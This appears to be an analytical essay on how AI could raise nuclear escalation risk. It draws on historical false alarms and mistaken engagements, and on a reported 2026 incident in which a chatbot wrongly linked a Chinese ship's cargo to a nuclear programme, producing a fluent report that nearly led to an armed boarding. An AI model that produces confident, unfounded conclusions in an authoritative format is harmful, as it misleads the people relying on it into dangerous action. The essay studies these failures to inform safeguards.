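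Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window". The United States plans for attacks on enemy nuclear forces to reduce the harm they could do. If its leaders feared that they were about to lose the communications and sensors needed for these attacks, they might feel pressure to act while they still could. In a later preface, he stresses that such attacks would almost certainly fail and that Russia and China would keep their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The danger comes from leaders who don't fully understand this. An AI system that made the attacks look more promising than they were would lower these leaders' estimate of *A* without changing its actual value.

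*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives four reasons why the risk is growing. Conventional weapons are getting better at hitting command systems, those systems increasingly serve both nuclear and conventional forces, the United States has cut its backups to save money, and all three countries are developing plans to attack such systems in a conventional war. None of these reasons requires AI, but SIPRI argues that AI could amplify the risk if it leads either the attacker or the target to believe that such attacks will succeed. In its example, an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both nuclear and conventional forces leads the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

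An AI system could contribute to this kind of escalation even if it made no errors. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton on the DF-26, a Chinese missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. He imagines American forces hunting DF-26s they believe are conventional and accidentally destroying nuclear weapons. A classifier might identify every DF-26 launcher correctly, but the outside of a launcher may not show which warhead it carries, so the forces using the classifier could still misjudge what a strike meant to China.

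A country's nuclear posture affects how quickly it could respond to such a loss. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes of a warning. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any launch and leaves more time to discover a mistake. That protection may not last, since Acton reported in 2019 that China seemed to be considering launching while under attack, at least during crises. Such a policy would make the loss of its warning satellites much more frightening.

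The war in Ukraine shows that conventional attacks on nuclear forces do not automatically cause nuclear escalation. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and against a missile-warning radar. In 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to include drones among the attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons, but it did not respond to these strikes with a nuclear attack. However, Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so its ability to retaliate was never in serious doubt. A country with a few dozen launchers in one region might react differently.

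### Reasons to expect less danger

Horowitz sets out the arguments on both sides and thinks much depends on how secure states already feel. He points out that AI could give leaders more time to consider a response by recognising a missile launch sooner, and people think more carefully when they are less rushed. SIPRI expects AI to shorten the time for decisions, but the two claims are compatible because SIPRI is describing the pace of the war rather than the speed of detection. A warning system might give leaders two more minutes after a launch, while AI-driven operations shorten the period before the launch from days to hours.

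The time AI can save has a practical limit. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated nuclear attacks, since there is no large set of real ones. If leaders spend the extra minutes deciding whether to believe the software, they gain little.

Horowitz also doubts that AI will soon make nuclear forces easy to destroy. Those who think it will point to drones that watch mobile launchers continuously, and to sensors that detect submarines passing through narrow stretches of sea, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. But an attacker has to track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move, while the defender is trying to hide them. At sea, better software does not change the fact that small underwater drones have little power and cannot communicate easily, or that an attacker would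 need a huge number of sensors.

Arithmetic supports his view for large forces. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, it would destroy an entire force of ten about 60% of the time, but an entire force of forty only about 13% of the time. Even at 99% per launcher, at least one of the forty would survive about a third of the time, and one missile could destroy a city. SIPRI similarly expects large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

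Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. To show how far experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to need about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself. It took less than ten, so software forecasts from that period deserve little trust, though batteries and underwater communication have not advanced as quickly. The difficulty of tracking launchers also does not fully answer Johnson, since a government that wrongly believes its missiles are exposed has the same reason to fire them early as one that is right.

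Horowitz's most general argument is that states confident in their second strike have little reason to take chances with AI. They can tolerate slower systems and keep people involved because they could still retaliate after an attack. States that fear losing their weapons are more likely to accept an unreliable system in return for speed, perhaps even one that retaliates automatically. This is a plausible reason to expect caution from the United States, and Horowitz finds senior American officials unenthusiastic about putting AI at the core of nuclear operations. But a state's confidence depends partly on its rivals. If one country gets better at tracking another's launchers, the second may turn to risky automation it previously didn't need.

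Russia does not fit the argument well. Its arsenal is among the largest and most varied in the world, yet it has pursued Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's. He adds that autocratic leaders may prefer machines to soldiers who might disobey, a motive that a secure second strike would not remove. He also worries about North Korea and Pakistan, but because they may see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable. They are also among the states whose launchers AI-aided tracking is most likely to threaten.

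## False alarms and mistaken engagements before modern AI

Long before modern AI, warning systems reported attacks that weren't happening and crews fired at the wrong aircraft. These cases are the best available evidence of how people behave when a system misleads them about *p*, the chance that the other side is about to strike. American files on false missile warnings are detailed and partly declassified, but the Soviet accounts rest largely on what a few officers remembered years later.

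| Case | What went wrong | Who had authority | Time to decide | What stopped escalation, or failed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine B-59, October 1962 | The captain thought he was under attack | The captain, if war had begun | A few minutes | Another officer saw that the Americans were signalling |
| Stray U-2, October 1962 | An American spy plane flew into Soviet airspace | Air-defence commanders on each side | Over an hour | The plane got out before fighters reached it |
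| US warning system, November 1979 | Test data appeared as a mass missile attack | The President for nuclear weapons, commanders for precautions | About six minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| US warning system, June 1980 | A faulty part produced false missile counts | As in 1979 | Minutes | The counts made no sense and the sensors showed nothing |
| Soviet warning system, September 1983 | Satellites reported five launches | Soviet leaders, several levels above the duty officer | Under 30 minutes | The duty officer judged the alarm false |
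| USS Vincennes, July 1988 | The crew took an airliner for a fighter | The ship's captain | About seven minutes | Nothing stopped the shot |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Air-defence systems took allied jets for missiles | The crews and their local commanders | About a minute in the first case | Nothing stopped the shots |
| Indian missile, March 2022 | A missile flew into Pakistan by mistake | Nobody ordered the launch | Under seven minutes of flight | Pakistan did not retaliate |

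### One day in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October one of them, B-59, had to surface among American ships and aircraft because its batteries were exhausted. In the popular version, the captain wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo and a colleague, Vasily Arkhipov, refused his consent. *Papers*, a Lawrence Journal-World report from a 2002 conference in Havana, quotes a historian as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

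The sources support a less clear-cut account. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, has translated Arkhipov's only known public account, a talk he gave in 1997. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, searchlights, and more than 300 cannon shells fired past it. When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up, he was blinded and could not tell what was happening. Arkhipov said Savitsky might have dived at once, and that nobody under water would then have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it. He left out his own part in the episode and, apart from quoting a newspaper headline, avoided the subject of nuclear weapons.

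The claim that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo comes from other men, none of whom was on the conning tower. One of them, Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, said in 2012 that Savitsky believed war had started and gave orders to dive and prepare the torpedo, but that a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. This account includes no vote, and it makes the blocked stairway almost as important as Arkhipov's intervention.

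The episode also shows how a false belief can lead a commander to think he is authorised to fire. The Archive points out that a submarine commander in wartime was certainly authorised to use his weapons. Savitsky thought the war had begun, so he would not have seen himself as disobeying anyone. The National Security Archive (2012) also describes extreme heat and equipment breakdowns on the Soviet submarines, which can't have helped his judgement.

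On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying an American U-2 near the North Pole to collect air samples, a routine flight that nobody had thought to cancel. The northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by, and he strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the crisis alert. Maultsby glided home almost out of fuel. The next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

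### False warnings at NORAD

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, had four serious false or ambiguous alarms between October 1979 and June 1980. Its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado analysed sensor data and sent the results to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also sent data directly to all four posts.

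*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how officers dealt with a suspicious signal. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If the signal still looked dangerous, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders and began steps to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have added the President, but nobody had called one by the time of the report.

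At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, was on the call. He later told his superior, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the duty officer should technically have moved to a higher level of alarm (Odom, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, 1979). No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed while the officer was still considering whether to do so. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes he thought were left (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

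On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack, which staff were using to test the computers, had somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD could never reproduce exactly how the error happened. It had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not been given the money.

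*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's reassuring account to President Carter of a false missile warning. NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and its staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. It took them less than six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. Nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but ten fighters took off, and so did the President's airborne command post, without him on board.

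Other accounts suggest that officials took the alarm more seriously. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, or with NORAD officers' statement to Senator Hart that December that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the outset. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski was told first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200, and was a minute away from calling Carter when he heard that other sensors showed nothing. Gates was relying on what Brzezinski had told him. In all these accounts, the alarm was false and sensor data showed this, but they differ on how long the people in charge believed it.

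The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed submarine-launched missiles. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why all the command posts soon decided the data were wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern expected in a real attack, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks.

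One aircraft, the Pacific Command's airborne command post, still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Preparations for take-off had begun when the threat assessment conference started.

NORAD traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. On 6 June, engineers trying to find the cause ran the system in the same configuration. This produced a second false attack warning, and bomber crews started their engines again. According to the National Security Archive, Brown later wrote to Carter that the suspected chip would not fail again in tests, which prompted Carter to put an exclamation mark beside the note.

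These alarms were visible abroad. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, an unnamed defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Running bombers' engines is a sensible precaution if missiles are coming, but a rival who knows that none are coming has to find another explanation.

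### What Stanislav Petrov prevented

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system that had entered service that year reported an American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, in command of the bunker that checked such warnings, decided the reports were false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a likely cause. The satellite was nearly 32,000 kilometres up, looking across the edge of the Earth at missile fields in Montana, and the sun was lined up with both because it was close to the autumn equinox. High clouds could have reflected enough sunlight into the infrared sensor to look like a missile's exhaust. They call this a guess, but the Soviet Union apparently started using another satellite the next year to watch the same fields from a different angle, which would remove this problem.

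Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual. But the radar could only have detected real missiles some minutes later, so at first the lack of a radar signal did not show that the alarm was false.

The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably overstates what he could have caused, as does Horowitz's milder statement that war "could have easily resulted" had he trusted the machine. Petrov had no authority to order a launch. Several headquarters stood between him and the political leadership, and Soviet forces at the time were organised mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so a satellite alarm alone should not have led to a launch. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes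 the danger as a "preliminary command", which would have opened the command chain so that it could carry a launch order if one came.

Even Petrov's role in passing on the warning is uncertain. Forden and colleagues think the system may have alerted the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered people there calling him for information. In their account he took no action, while Horowitz and Chatham House say he reported a false alarm to his superiors. He still made a good decision under great pressure, and he could not have known what his superiors would do if he had answered differently. Even a preliminary command would have been dangerous during that tense autumn, and American intelligence might have noticed it.

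### When nobody caught the error

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had identified it as an F-14 fighter. Some reported it descending towards the ship, but the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded it as climbing. Captain Will Rogers fired under his authority to act in self-defence. The captain of a nearby American frigate later wrote that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat.

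When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly, but a frightened crew in the middle of a gunfight mistook it for the attack they expected. The case weakens the hope that people will correct machines' errors. The shooting did not widen the war, partly because Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting Iraq. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later.

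In the Patriot cases the software made the first mistake. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing its two crew. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly was not working. The battery also lacked proper links to neighbouring units that might have corrected the error. Its crew believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and fired. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after mistaking the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. Experiments on automation bias have since studied the same habit.

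Both aircraft belonged to the same coalition as the batteries, so the deaths could not start a war, but the same errors on a border between two nuclear powers might have started one.

On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile launched accidentally during what India called routine maintenance and came down about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the accident two days later, blaming a technical malfunction, and in August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan had tracked the missile but could not tell during the flight what it carried or why it was coming, and it later complained that India had not warned it at once. A single missile fired outside a crisis was unlikely to be the start of a war, and Petrov had doubted a warning of five missiles for much the same reason. That reasoning would have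 been much weaker during an India–Pakistan crisis, with each side already expecting a strike.

### What near misses prove

People draw opposite lessons from this history, based on two facts that are both weak evidence of the size of the risk. Some point out that no false alarm has ever caused a nuclear war, and others that there have been a frightening number of false alarms.

Suppose there have been 20 serious alarms, each with a 1% chance of leading to war. The chance of avoiding war every time is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 0.1% per alarm, it is about 98%. Avoiding war was the likely result either way, even though one risk is ten times the other. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally plausible should give the lower one a probability of only about 55% after 20 alarms without war, and would need roughly 250 such alarms to favor it ten to one. Twenty alarms without war are stronger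 evidence against much higher risks, since at 10% per alarm the chance of avoiding war every time is only 12%.

This arithmetic assumes that someone can count the alarms and treats them all as alike, though they differ. Hart and Goldwater report 3,703 routine missile display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, another 147 about possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. (Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, or GAO, counted five threat assessment conferences.) If each of the 147 had carried a 1% chance of war, the chance of war within those 18 months would have been about 77%, so the typical alarm must have been much safer than that. But the few alarms that went further, or any that might come during a crisis, could be far more dangerous, and these counts wouldn't show it.

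American assessments of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms differ. Senators Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war in any way. GAO wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". A faulty chip should not cause bomber crews to start their engines, but that step is still far from starting a war. Near misses are better evidence of how a disaster could happen than of how likely it is, because investigators can see which checks failed and which one finally worked.

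### Normal accidents or working safeguards?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their staff are. These systems are both complex, so that small faults can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one step follows another too fast for people to intervene. A nuclear power station has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but little happens there quickly. Adding safety devices may not help, since each is one more part that can interact with the rest.

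In June 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD turned routine test messages into false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD sent these messages all day as a safety check, to make sure that its lines to other command posts stayed open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display that showed what it was sending to the other posts.

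In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the history of US nuclear forces. The rival view, high reliability theory, holds that backups, training and learning from mistakes can make even dangerous systems very safe. Sagan concluded that the nuclear record fit Perrow's theory better. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument about NORAD, officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals instead of the system's design, and convinced themselves that the system was foolproof. A false alarm that coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have ended worse.

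The timing of the alarms supports Sagan. In November 1979 Brown told Carter that the possibility of such an incident happening again "has been eliminated". In March 1980 NORAD's commander wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. A minor false alert followed on 28 May, and false warnings of attack came days later, on 3 and 6 June. Both men, however, were talking about test data reaching the live system, which a separate $16 million test centre was later built to prevent. The June fault was different, and Brown then warned Carter to expect further unrelated malfunctions.

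Those who think the safeguards worked also have good evidence. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people caught the equipment's errors. Officers at each stage dismissed almost everything that reached them, and the alarms of November and June never reached the point of a decision about nuclear weapons. Sagan's worse scenarios did not happen, so he can't show how officers would have behaved in them.

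The checks held in November and June because the faults lay in NORAD's own processing and messages, while the sensors were unaffected and the other command posts could check their data directly. This narrows the disagreement, since the success depended on those separate paths and is weaker evidence of how the checks would handle a fault that affects both paths at once.

A shared fault can make simultaneous false alarms much more common. For example, if two sensors each raise a false alarm one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same day only once in 10,000 days. If a shared fault, such as bad software that processes data from both, also triggers them together once in 1,000 days, joint false alarms become about eleven times as common, and nearly all of them come from the shared fault. Two AI classifiers trained on the same images could easily have such a fault in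 common.

### Evidence, time and room to doubt

The officers who stopped an alarm in these cases nearly always had other evidence to compare it with. Officers at the Pentagon had the direct sensor feeds, the duty officer in October 1979 had the absence of a second radar track, and Arkhipov had the view from the conning tower. Petrov had the least evidence, mainly a theory about how Americans would fight, which was reasonable in 1983 but would fail against an enemy who began with a small strike. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available inside the ship and the frigate's captain had judged the situation better, but Rogers did not change his mind in time.

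Time helped only when people could use it to get more evidence. In November 1979, six minutes were enough because staff could check the satellites within one minute. The captain of the Vincennes had seven minutes, but he was also fighting a surface battle and that was not enough. The Patriot crew had one minute and could not consult anyone.

An officer's freedom to doubt a warning depends on the rules as well as on his character. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack, so the crews started their engines even though NORAD had just said by phone that it saw nothing. After the false alarms, he was required, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first. A White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated describes another change, an open telephone line between the command centres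 so that officers could override a false computer warning by voice. In October 1979, the officer on duty had used his judgement where the procedure technically required him to raise the alarm, and an inquiry would have questioned the delay if the missile had been real.

Users of a warning system that is usually wrong learn to doubt it, which protects them from acting on false alarms but could lead them to dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater saw this risk and asked whether staff who had become good at recognising bad data could still have dealt with a real attack that came just after it. They wrote that checklists would be very useful under the pressure of a real attack, but questioned whether anyone could write one for every possible scenario.

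## AI-produced intelligence as the basis for military action

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

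The officers who dealt with NORAD's false alarms could check a strange display against the sensors behind it. A commander reading a finished intelligence report usually can't check its sources, and has to trust that someone further down the chain has.

### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives CNN's account of how the error travelled:

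1. An analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the official list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report.
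4. The report circulated and the military began preparing an interception. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

The second step merged two kinds of evidence that readers need to keep apart, because a trade website and an intercepted phone call deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose an intercept mentions pumps for an Iranian customer, and a website says that the pumps' maker also supplies nuclear plants. Both statements may be true without the ship carrying anything nuclear, but a fluent paragraph can easily join them into a single alarming conclusion. (This example is invented. Nobody has published what the chatbot was working from.)

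The third step made the mistake harder to see because, Schuler writes, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A standard report used to be fair evidence that a person had spent hours studying the sources, because there was no other way to produce one. A language model can produce the same headings and measured tone in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the contents.

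The analyst had asked what was on the ship, but the people planning the interception then had to work out how to stop it.

It is unclear why officials looked again. CNN, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), reported only that they "dug deeper" just before the planned operation. If every such operation gets a close review of its intelligence before the final order, the system worked, though late, but it is also possible that officials found the error by luck because one officer happened to be curious. Keating notes that CNN's report explains neither how the error came to light nor exactly how the analyst used the AI.

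### What rests on unnamed sources

CNN's account of the episode relies entirely on four unnamed people. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other person, said military planes were in the air. A single source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The evidence that an operation was under way is fairly good for a story of this kind, but the claim about war is one person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding with force, or with only a furious protest.

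CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. According to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), it is also unknown whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The type of chatbot matters for any remedy because a government tool might keep records of which documents it used, while commercial software chosen by an analyst might not.

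The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based headquarters where the intelligence reportedly originated, did not respond to CNN's questions. On the day the story appeared, a defence official told Europa Press that the department remained committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence and to the responsible integration of new technology, but declined to discuss particular reports or alleged plans. Beijing had not commented by the next day. President Trump announced the same day that he was barring CNN and two other outlets from the White House for what he called fake news, without saying whether the ship story was a reason. Keating's article of 2 October still relies on CNN's account and mentions no official confirmation.

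If the account is right, the chatbot was probably an unintended actor. Its output led the military to prepare an interception, and nobody with authority over that decision had meant for the chatbot to invent a cargo. The weakest point in this classification is that the military might have made the same choice without the chatbot. An analyst working alone might have read the manifest and seen nothing unusual, but if the intercepts themselves looked alarming, a tired analyst might have made the same mistake.

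### What one flag is worth

Nearly all of an accurate tool's alarms can be false if what it looks for is rare. For example, if one cargo in 10,000 contains nuclear weapons components, and a chatbot flags 95% of those cargoes and 1% of the others, about 99% of its alarms will be false. These numbers are illustrative, and a real chatbot might do better or much worse.

Of a million cargoes, 100 are real shipments, and the chatbot flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent cargoes. A flagged cargo therefore has just under a 1% chance (95 in 10,094) of being a real shipment.

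| Checks so far | Real shipments flagged | Innocent cargoes flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot flag | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The same chatbot rewrites its finding | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A colleague checks after reading the chatbot's summary | 90 | 3,000 | 3% |
| An independent check | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two independent checks | 86 | 1 | 99% |

The independent checks in the table are as accurate as the chatbot but make their mistakes for unrelated reasons. One such check raises the chance that the flag is right to about 47%, because it clears 99% of the innocent cargoes and keeps the flag on 95% of the real shipments. When the chatbot rewrites its own finding, it is as likely to write up a false flag as a true one. The analyst in the ship case used AI twice, but the second use therefore added no evidence that the finding was true.

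Many real checks are only partly independent. The colleague in the table has read the chatbot's summary, finds it persuasive, and wrongly confirms 30% of its false flags, while someone who hadn't read it would confirm 1%. This keeps the chance at about 3%. A second chatbot that reads the same documents may be no better. A photograph of the ship being loaded is stronger evidence, because whatever caused the chatbot's error is unlikely to have affected the camera.

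However, analysts do not pick ships at random. If other intelligence has already narrowed the field until one ship in 100 is carrying a real shipment, a single flag raises the chance to about 49%, and a confirming independent check then raises it to nearly 99%. This may well describe the Chinese ship, which somebody had some reason to examine in the middle of a war. But the earlier suspicion has to come from evidence the chatbot did not use. If the chatbot relied on the same intercept that first made the ship look suspicious, the calculation would count that intercept twice.

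Faster analysis also changes which ships get examined. An analyst who needs a day for each manifest will look only at the few ships that already seem odd. With a chatbot, the same analyst can go through every manifest in the region in a morning. Most of those ships will have nothing suspicious about them, so a larger share of the chatbot's flags will be false even though its accuracy has not changed.

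Even a 1% chance deserves some response when nuclear weapons are involved. The flag has raised the probability almost a hundredfold, which easily justifies spending a few hours on port photographs or discreetly asking another government, but not sending armed men onto a Chinese ship. If a report presents the finding as a fact, a reader who mistakes a 1% chance for near-certainty will choose to board the ship instead of investigating further.

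### Why people accept the output

Keating calls the ship case an apparent textbook example of automation bias, which psychologists were studying long before chatbots existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students carry out a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

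On a few occasions the aid failed to report a problem. Students without an aid responded correctly to these events 97% of the time, but those with one did so only 59% of the time, because many had stopped watching the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges plainly contradicted, students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time. The psychologists called missing a problem an error of omission and following bad advice an error of commission. The mistake about the Chinese ship looks like an error of commission, and a warning system that missed a real missile would make errors of omission likely.

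Students in a laboratory might be careless because they have little at stake, but related work with professional pilots found similar errors. Mistakes were also easier to catch in the experiment than in an analyst's job, because the students could have glanced at a gauge, while the analyst would have had to go back through the manifest and the intercepts.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to AI advice in a military task. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice attributed to a human analyst and others received advice attributed to an AI system, and the researchers measured whether they changed their answers.

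People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Participants' self-confidence, the difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected their trust. The participants were members of the general public, not soldiers, and telling two aircraft apart is simpler than judging an intelligence report. Still, the result is awkward for a military that is giving chatbots to everyone. Orland (2026) reports in *AI hallucination of Chinese nuclear components almost led to US military attack* that a Pentagon representative told Congress in June 2026 that 1.5 million personnel had used its generative AI tools. Many of them have probably used AI enough to feel comfortable with it without learning where it fails.

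Language models may also persuade people in ways that a cockpit aid cannot. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research which found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on an answer they knew was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users gave people false confidence and kept them within their existing beliefs. An analyst who already suspects a ship might ask whether its cargo could have a nuclear use. The correct answer is yes for much industrial equipment, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will build on that answer to support the analyst's suspicion.

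Horowitz expects overtrust in a technology to pass after the early hype period. As the technology improves, people may come to trust it less than it deserves, which Horowitz calls a "trust gap". Undertrust is also risky, because a commander who has read about the Chinese ship might throw out the next AI-assisted report unread, even if it is true. The aim is calibration, where people's expectations match what the technology can do, but a military may not reach it before a crisis occurs.

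Pilots could learn over years how far to trust an autopilot because it stayed the same. Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new language models into service makes this harder for analysts. An analyst who has learned where one model goes wrong may have to start again with the next, and a better model's errors are likely to be rarer and harder to spot.

The volume of information also affects judgement. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin wrote about information overload in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026, and had set out the underlying psychology in a 2020 chapter. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* argues that leaders under pressure rely on fast, intuitive thinking that serves people badly in nuclear decisions. It also discusses the prominence effect, in which people choosing between goals tend to favour whichever option is best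 on the goal that is easiest to defend, even if they say they value the others just as much. To an officer with two hundred reports to read, the phrase "nuclear weapons components" stands out. Stopping such a shipment is easy to defend afterwards, and doubts about the source may seem minor.

Software that summarises the two hundred reports would relieve the overload. It would also determine which phrases the officer sees and give the officer less reason to open the originals.

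### The school at Minab

The evidence that AI supplied bad intelligence is much weaker for the February 2026 strike on the girls' school in Minab, which is often described as another such case. The strike relied on an outdated record of the building.

People had reasons to suspect AI. Central Command was using Claude inside Maven, which the software company Palantir built. Military Times reported that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

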